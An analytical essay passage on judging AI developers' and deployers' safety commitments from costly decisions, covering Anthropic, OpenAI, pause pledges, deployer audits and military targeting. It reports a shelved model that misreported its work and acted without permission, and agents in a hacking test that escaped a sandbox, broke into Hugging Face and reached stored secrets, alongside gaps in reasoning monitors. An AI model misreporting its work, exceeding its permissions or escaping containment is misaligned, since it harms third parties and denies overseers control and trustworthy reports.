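4. Write down rival explanations, and for each one some evidence that would support it.
5. Ask what a company indifferent to safety would have done.

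Suppose a developer learns a week before launch that its coding model sometimes deletes users' files, and it postpones the launch by a month, at a cost of $40 million in sales. If its lawyers think that launching on time carries a 10 percent chance of a $600 million settlement, the expected legal cost of launching is $60 million. A company that cared only about money would also postpone, so the delay is no evidence of concern for safety. If the lawyers put the chance at 2 percent, the expected cost falls to $12 million and such a company would launch. A developer that postpones anyway has given up $28 million for something else, perhaps its users' safety or its reputation.

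The third step can change what a decision shows. If a tester knew about the deleted files but the managers who approved the launch did not, launching on time reveals poor internal reporting and very little about what the managers valued. Hindsight can distort the fifth step, because people who know what a company did easily believe that any company would have done the same. It helps to ask someone who knows the facts but not the outcome.

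### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Anthropic could have accepted the demand or agreed to vaguer wording that each side could interpret differently.

The contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million. By Gallagher's account, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in the spring of 2026, so even the full amount was about 1 percent of a year's sales. But the Pentagon had also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could have driven away other military contractors, so the total cost was probably well above $200 million. If Anthropic's leaders thought the Pentagon would back down, though, they expected to lose much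 less than the company did.

A public refusal also had benefits for Anthropic. It competes for customers and researchers, some of whom dislike military work, and it may have feared lawsuits over illegal surveillance. If those were its only motives, it should have given way once its losses outweighed these benefits. It held firm even when it lost the contract, which suggests that its leaders cared about the two limits themselves. This isn't conclusive, because the publicity grew along with the losses.

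The refusal is good evidence about those two uses of AI and much weaker evidence about anything else. Anthropic was not rejecting military work in general, and the institute lists it among four developers that once banned military uses and later sought defense partnerships. A company could care a great deal about autonomous weapons and still cut short its tests of a new chatbot. Amid its tensions with defense officials, Anthropic dropped its main promise to pause development, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. An analyst who had studied only the refusal would have formed a very different opinion of the company from one who had studied only the dropped promise.

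### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

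OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with extra monitoring, offered it to a few customers or retrained it first. Instead, it shelved the model and worked on the safety of later ones, which it expected to be more capable. The price was the extra income a somewhat better model would have brought in until the next one was ready. If a developer takes in $3 billion a month and a new model would raise that by 2 percent, shelving the model for six weeks costs about $90 million. The money already spent on training is not part of the price, because OpenAI could not recover it either way.

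OpenAI's loss from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably modest for a company of its size. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz.

An assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company indifferent to safety might have held it back to avoid losing customers. OpenAI had legal reasons for caution too, since California's attorney general had announced an investigation that month, according to Xinhua. Publicity is a less convincing motive. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), although its head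 of safety systems, Saachi Jain, had given the newspaper an interview.

*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* supports the safety explanation because it had already described an alignment test (a check that a model behaves as intended) that could block a model even from internal use. Since OpenAI was already using such tests to stop models, it is harder to argue that it invented a safety reason to cover a commercial decision. The decision would have been much stronger evidence if customers had liked the fault, as they might like flattery, because fixing it would then have reduced OpenAI's sales.

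### Models with restricted hacking abilities

Several developers have restricted who can use models that are very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 per run. Anthropic did not offer this version to the general public. In June 2026 it released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, and one of its managers said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

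Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. An analyst should give a company no credit for a restriction that the government imposed, but Anthropic had limited access to Mythos before the order. It may have expected the government to step in. If so, it gave up less than it seemed to by limiting access, because an unrestricted release was not an option.

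OpenAI's case is better documented. On August 7, the company said its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, then planned to offer the model widely while initially limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

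A shortage of computing power could also plausibly explain some of these restrictions. A developer without enough chips to serve everyone could present a small launch as caution. An analyst can test this by looking at what the developer restricted. Withholding a whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, saves a lot of computing power. Blocking only a model's hacking functions, as OpenAI did with Astra, saves little, and the monitoring OpenAI added uses more. The shortage explanation therefore fits Mythos better than Astra.

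A restriction can also work as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful. But a company that wanted only the advertising would have little reason to make its safeguards effective. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests that attackers had disguised or reworded, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement suggests real engineering work, though an outside test would be more convincing.

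OpenAI's framework also required stronger safeguards at the critical level, and California can fine developers that violate their frameworks. The Astra decision was therefore partly a choice and partly compliance with an existing commitment. OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An analyst should judge the Astra decision by the version in force at the time and treat the rewriting as a separate decision.

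### Rewriting the promise to pause

A company that promises to stop when a model becomes too dangerous has named a price it is willing to pay. Four of the largest developers have since weakened or dropped such promises, by the Future of Life Institute's count, and some of them cited competitors. The wording changed as follows at three of them:

| Developer | Earlier wording | Later wording | Date of change | Next major model |
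|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections (2024) | Adopting its protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones | February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards (2023) | "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | April 2025 | o3, the next day |
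| Anthropic | "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (2025) | If one developer paused while others went ahead, this "could result in a world that is less safe" | February 2026 | Mythos, that spring |

The fourth company, Meta, already had its "uniquely enable" condition in the framework it published in February 2025, two months before its Llama 4 models. Under that condition, Meta can be released from its promise if a rival has an equally dangerous model. Calling the clause "weakened" is therefore harsh, though it has much the same effect as the changes other companies made later.

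Under the clause, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment before lowering its requirements, and it would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The clause weakens OpenAI's promise, but OpenAI has not been seen to use it so far. It made no difference to o3, because OpenAI judged that model to be below its "high" risk level. It could have made a difference to Astra, but OpenAI delayed the release and did not invoke the clause in its posts about the model.

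Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because the company had promised the most. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, removed the promise that Anthropic would pause whatever its rivals did. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

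Anthropic gave two kinds of reason. The first was its experience with the policy. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. One shortcoming was that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. The second reason was that stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

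The critics accept much of this account. Gallagher thinks the original policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate safety promises that cut into returns. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the old policy with producing stronger safeguards and encouraging rivals to write their own frameworks. He argues that Anthropic has now essentially given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

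Anthropic's defenders and critics also disagree about how firm the original promise was. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. The commenter was replying to a passage that accepted Anthropic's responsibility for giving that impression. The report is one person's memory of private conversations, but the written policy was a public commitment, so it was reasonable for readers to take it literally.

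The two reasons support different changes. If thresholds are hard to measure, the natural remedy is better tests or an outside judge, and the difficulty doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause. The argument about rivals does support dropping a pause that applies to one company alone. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so it needs to explain what changed. Its best answer is that it expected governments and other developers to follow, but governments moved much more slowly than it had hoped.

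A company indifferent to safety could have kept the popular promise and quietly declared each new model to be below the threshold, which outsiders would have found hard to disprove. Anthropic instead changed the text openly and accepted the bad headlines. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added duties, including a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. The revision is therefore weak evidence of indifference, but it is strong evidence that Anthropic no longer intended to make the sacrifice it had promised. Anyone who trusted the company more because of that promise should now trust it less.

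The timing also matters, because Mythos became public within months of the revision. If Anthropic's leaders already knew that Mythos might force a pause when they approved version 3.0, they removed the promise just as it was about to constrain them. If they had settled on the new text before anyone had tested the model, the explanation based on experience is more believable. Dated drafts and test results would show which happened, but outsiders don't have them.

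### Offers to pause if everyone does

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that the offers had heavy conditions. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under identical and verifiable terms, and no company promised to go first. The companies also didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

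These conditions make an endorsement cheaper. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion and needs the agreement of six parties. If each is 80 percent likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all six agree is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, and the expected cost of the offer is about $2.6 billion. At 50 percent each, the chance falls to about 1.6 percent and the expected cost to about $156 million. In practice the parties would influence each other, which could raise the chance considerably. But a company can always lower the expected cost of its offer by adding a condition that others are unlikely to meet.

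A careful company that fears careless rivals would offer to pause if others did, and so would an indifferent company that expects no agreement. Their next steps are more likely to differ. A company that wants the pause has reason to propose a trigger for it, pay for ways to verify that others have stopped, and let inspectors into its own data centers first. An indifferent company has no reason to do any of this, because an agreement would oblige it to stop.

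OpenAI did pause some work alone that August. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI was responding to an accident that Anthropic hadn't had, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI cared more. OpenAI's decision does show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, though that is far shorter than the pause the companies say they can't undertake alone.

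### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

The accident was the July break-in at Hugging Face. The hacking test that led to it had fewer safeguards than OpenAI uses for its products. AI agents that should have been isolated used a shared file service to exchange messages and found a way onto the internet. Two decisions OpenAI made before the break-in are better evidence of its priorities than the break-in itself.

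A careful developer may have more accidents than a careless one if it runs more tests. Suppose a careful developer runs 200 hacking tests a year, each with a 0.5 percent chance that a model escapes, and a careless developer runs 20, each with a 2 percent chance. The careful developer has about a 63 percent chance of at least one escape, and the careless one about 33 percent. If only one of them had an escape, it was more likely the careful one. Developers that monitor their models closely also find more incidents. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the break-in that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

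To judge OpenAI's decisions, an analyst needs to know who had which information. This timeline combines the Axios report with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff, who decided not to stop the test |
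| July 5–8 | After an outage, the security team rebuilt the file service and testing resumed | Security leaders, who did not understand the significance of the message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual activity led staff to connect OpenAI's agents to the break-in | Security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | Everyone |

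The decision on June 27 looks terrible in hindsight. The staff on call could have stopped the test, which would probably have delayed it. But they may not have known what the other team had seen in May, and most alerts are harmless. Their decision is better evidence of poor communication and unclear rules than of anyone valuing a test result above another company's security. OpenAI later said it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

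OpenAI's choice of what to monitor is more revealing. It already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it ran them on many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Wider coverage would have been a real burden, since the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent overhead. The company says it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which may have been a sincere misjudgment. But testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards reduced is an obvious candidate for close monitoring, and leaving it out was a standing policy rather than one employee's hurried decision.

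The California Attorney General goes further in the complaint filed in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replies that it had tested the environment and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out. Both could be right, since perhaps nobody could have predicted those particular flaws, but after May at least one team had reason to think that agents could get out somehow.

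OpenAI's conduct afterwards is hard to interpret because self-interest could explain some of it. It disclosed its role one day after making the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and might have traced it to OpenAI. It paused training to strengthen its systems, but the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords. A company that cared only about itself would have fixed that too. The better evidence of commitment to safety is that OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until August 28 while it raised its security requirements and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Improving security alone would not have required studying the models' behavior.

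Another possible motive for the pause was to prevent more staff departures. Several senior safety employees had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone without the pause. Freedman also considered the pause a legitimate effort. If OpenAI paused to keep its researchers, that would still be useful to know, because a company that risks losing staff when it is careless will probably behave better than one that doesn't. But the restraint might end if those employees left.

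OpenAI was partly open about the attack. It gave METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety, about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. But it asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That period covers the agents' attack but excludes the warnings in May and June and the decision to resume testing after the outage. The outside investigators could therefore explain the models' behavior much better than that of OpenAI's managers. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

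The lawsuit may fill some of these gaps, since a court can order a company to produce dated messages and documents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. Legal pressure also makes later conduct harder to interpret, because once states have asked a company to preserve its documents, even a company indifferent to safety has good reason to appear careful. OpenAI's suspension of some of its riskiest research immediately after the incident is therefore better evidence than anything it did after the subpoenas arrived, although its lawyers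 could have anticipated them.

### The decisions nobody hears about

Outsiders learned of all these decisions through dramatic events such as a lost contract, a canceled product or a break-in. They rarely hear that a company quietly moved a launch from March to April after a worrying test, or approved a launch despite one. The June 27 decision was a quiet approval, and it would probably have stayed secret if the agents had stopped before reaching Hugging Face.

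Even a large number of known decisions can give the wrong impression. Suppose a company faces 100 decisions in which safety competes with speed, and it chooses safety in 20. It announces ten of those, and outsiders learn of only four of the 80 in which it chose speed. They see the company choose safety in ten of 14 decisions, or 71 percent. A second company chooses safety in 60 of its 100 decisions but announces none of them, and four of its other 40 decisions leak. Outsiders know of only those four, so they never see this company choose safety, although it did so three times as often as the first.

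The same problem affects claims that a decision was unusual. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra may have been the first *public* case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Other developers may have done so earlier without announcing it. Incident counts can also mislead. If California's count of the times OpenAI lost control of its agents is right, the public list omitted about two thirds of them.

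Investigations after an accident are biased in the other direction. Investigators search the preceding weeks for ignored warnings and usually find some, but they don't examine the weeks in which staff ignored similar alerts and nothing happened. To judge whether the June 27 decision was unusually careless, an outsider would need to know how many such alerts OpenAI's staff received that summer, how often they stopped a test, and how often stopping turned out to be unnecessary.

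Each developer could publish, without revealing technical secrets, how many launches and tests its safety staff asked to delay each year, how many its managers delayed and for how long, and how many they allowed to proceed. An auditor could check these figures against internal records, including those of cases where the company chose speed and nothing went wrong.

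## Organizations that deploy AI built by others

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models, and journalists and watchdog groups follow them closely. Far more organizations use AI that someone else built, for example to screen job applicants, sort patients, approve loans or choose military targets. Few of these deployers publish a safety policy, so outsiders who want to check their promises often find only a paragraph about "responsible AI" on a website.

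Deployers also face different choices from developers. A hospital usually can't retrain a model or delay its release, but it can test the model on its own patients, have staff review the results, watch for errors, investigate incidents and switch the system off. Each of these takes money or time, so it can be evidence of the hospital's priorities.

Testing is one safety task that a developer can't do on the deployer's behalf. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked a widely used sepsis warning tool from Epic, a medical records software company, against about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. It also performed much worse than Epic's figures had suggested. Those figures may have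 been accurate for the hospitals that supplied the data, but a hospital that relied on them would not have known how well the tool worked for its own patients.

Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65 percent of American hospitals in a national survey used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent said they had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent said they had tested for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, but the questions were about specific acts.

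### What organizations say about themselves

Broader surveys mostly cover policies. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index includes a survey, run with the consulting firm McKinsey, of business leaders in many industries in 2024 and 2025. Nobody in China took part, and the chapter on the results doesn't give the number of respondents. The leaders described their own organizations, so their answers may contain the same artifacts as other questionnaires.

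The best-known result is that the share of organizations with no responsible-AI (RAI) policies fell from 24 to 11 percent. This figure comes from a survey question about the effects of such policies, with "Have not implemented RAI policies" as one possible answer. The 11 percent excludes everyone who skipped the question. It is safer to say that 89 percent of those who answered did not report lacking a policy, and some of them may have a policy that their staff do not read.

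Fewer organizations reported measures in operation. On a four-point scale of maturity, where level 3 means that all necessary practices are in place, the average was 2.3. Respondents also said which risks they considered relevant and which they were actively reducing:

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
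| Unintended actions by AI | 44% | 29% |
| Unexplainable results | 36% | 23% |
| Unfairness | 30% | 22% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

Inaccurate AI loses money for the company that uses it, so a company would have reason to reduce errors even if it didn't care about other people. Unfair treatment by AI mostly harms applicants and customers, and the share of organizations working to reduce it fell from 29 percent in 2024 to 22 percent in 2025.

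Only 16 percent said their policies had slowed product launches, while 19 percent said the policies had sped them up. The 16 percent matter most here because they reported giving something up.

Reports of incidents are harder to interpret. In both years, 8 percent of organizations said they had experienced an AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. If 500 organizations had answered each year, only 40 would have reported an incident, and the rise would be from 12 organizations to 20. A deployer that never checks its system's results can also truthfully report zero incidents because it hasn't detected any.

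The obstacles respondents named most often were gaps in knowledge and training (59 percent), limited resources (48 percent), regulatory uncertainty (41 percent) and technical limitations (38 percent). Only 14 percent named a lack of executive support, which is unsurprising because the respondents were business leaders. Limited resources also partly reflect executives' priorities, because executives set the budgets. Among organizations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41 percent expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. At $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1 percent of the total.

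### Hiring algorithms in New York City

A New York City law gave researchers an unusual chance to compare statements about responsible AI with observable practice. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

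The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The absence of audit reports for about 95 percent of employers does not by itself show that those employers were breaking the law.

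That conclusion doesn't follow, because the law applies only to some employers. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion reached on other grounds. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish that decision. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might consider its tool outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 18 audits are therefore compatible with a compliance rate anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent. If 100 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the rate would be 18 percent.

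The audits that employers did publish should also be read with caution. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool, or decide that the law never covered it, and publish nothing. Two audits can also arrive at the same ratio through very different checks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how they access an algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An employer may even exclude some historical data from the audit if it discloses the exclusion.

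In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law and called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one potential breach, while the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that the department had missed.

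The 17 breaches were only potential, and 32 companies can't establish a citywide rate. Still, these findings show that a clean result from the department was weak evidence that an employer had complied. According to a summary from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The employers that published least were therefore the hardest to catch. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

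The city has a similar problem with its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on them to say which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual list documented a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting or greater use of AI.

### Penalties for false claims

Regulators have had more success against organizations that made specific claims about their AI. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia, which paid $225,000, and Global Predictions, which paid $175,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their personal data in an AI system that chose investments, but the SEC found that Delphia had no such system. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors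 about software that took orders at drive-throughs. Presto had said that the software removed the need for human order takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's financial condition.

False claims can also mislead the organizations that buy AI. Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals a tool that summarized patients' records, and advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to tell customers how it calculated such figures.

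The Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the case closest to an ordinary deployer's duties, concerned the company's conduct. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters without taking reasonable steps to test its accuracy, and that staff had followed and accused innocent customers. In December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

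These cases don't show how common false claims are, since regulators investigate very few companies. But regulators acted against Delphia and Presto over factual statements that could be checked against what their software did, not over vague puffery.

### Nolla Health's promises in Utah

Nolla Health, a New York company with an acne treatment app, has made unusually checkable promises about how it uses AI. In October 2026, it announced that Utah had authorized its system to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments without an office visit. Physicians would check less as the pilot went on. The published accounts agree on that but differ on the details:

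| Stage | ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | A physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day |
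| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | A physician reviews a sample each week |

An outsider who relied on the second account could accuse Nolla of breaking a promise by reviewing its samples monthly. The safety protocol attached to Nolla's contract with the state is the version to use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow that protocol and allows changes only with the written consent of all the parties. It also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, which makes a careless prescription more expensive for the company than it would be under the disclaimers common in software.

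According to ABC News, Nolla can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time, no patient suffers a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. These conditions are meaningful, but the samples are small. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3 percent. If none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6 percent.

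The agreement rate also depends on what the physicians see. A busy doctor who reads the AI's suggestion first may approve a treatment they would not have prescribed on their own. Nolla could test for this by having one physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Since two physicians check each early case, Nolla could also report how often they agree with each other, which would show whether 95 percent is a demanding standard. The company already claims that clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. Its chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the state's approval is the more independent check.

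In the last stage, sampling will miss many rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are dangerous. A 10 percent sample has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). Over three months, with 15 dangerous prescriptions, the chance rises to about 79 percent. Reviewing every reported side effect should help, but only after a patient has been harmed.

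An earlier Utah pilot gives some idea of how the state enforces such stages. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and in the pilot's first phase a clinician must authorize every renewal. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still checking every renewal. It invited the board to review figures on how often the physicians agreed with the AI.

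After about three months, Doctronic was still in the first phase, so the physicians' review was still in place, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Critics of the pilot could check that. The office had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, although outside testers found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. But the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists fostering innovation as well as protecting the public among its aims, so the office may be reluctant to report that a pilot has failed.

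### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

Responsibility is much harder to assign when several organizations share control. The US military chooses targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match them with weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

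On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International counted more than 150 dead, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

Anthropic's general usage policy restricts the use of Claude for weapons, but since 2024 the company has said it may adapt the policy for selected government agencies. The terms for military users therefore mattered more than the general policy, and in February Fortune (2026) described the guardrails in Anthropic's contract as the center of its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but neither would prohibit using Claude to propose a target for an officer to approve.

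In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the military's use of Claude had not violated the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". He also said that Anthropic had no access to the details and didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. The Next Web correctly objects that someone who doesn't know how Claude was used can't know whether a human made the decision, though Amodei said only that he thought the military had followed the principle.

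Anthropic seems to have had few ways of finding out how the military used Claude. Fortune reports that after an earlier military raid, a Palantir executive took an inquiry as a sign that Anthropic disapproved of how Claude had been used, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or raising concerns with partners outside routine technical conversations. Either way, Anthropic depended on its customers for information, and customers may resent being asked for it.

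The military controlled most of what mattered on the day. It decided how recent its information about a building had to be, how many targets to strike, how long officers spent on each and whether to fire. Palantir built the system that showed officers the AI's suggestions. Anthropic could test how Claude handles outdated records, warn its customers about the results, negotiate the terms or refuse to sell.

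Critics point to the speed of the campaign. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned that adding Claude could dilute human judgment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". The speed is a good reason to ask about the reviews, but it doesn't prove they were hasty. If each target needed half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 21 officers working around the clock could cover in a day. Officers may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. To judge the reviews, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed targets and how long they took.

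The cause of the strike is also unsettled. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* covered early reports that outdated targeting data may have led to a mistaken attack. By November, press reports citing US officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude played any part, or what the officer who approved the strike had seen.

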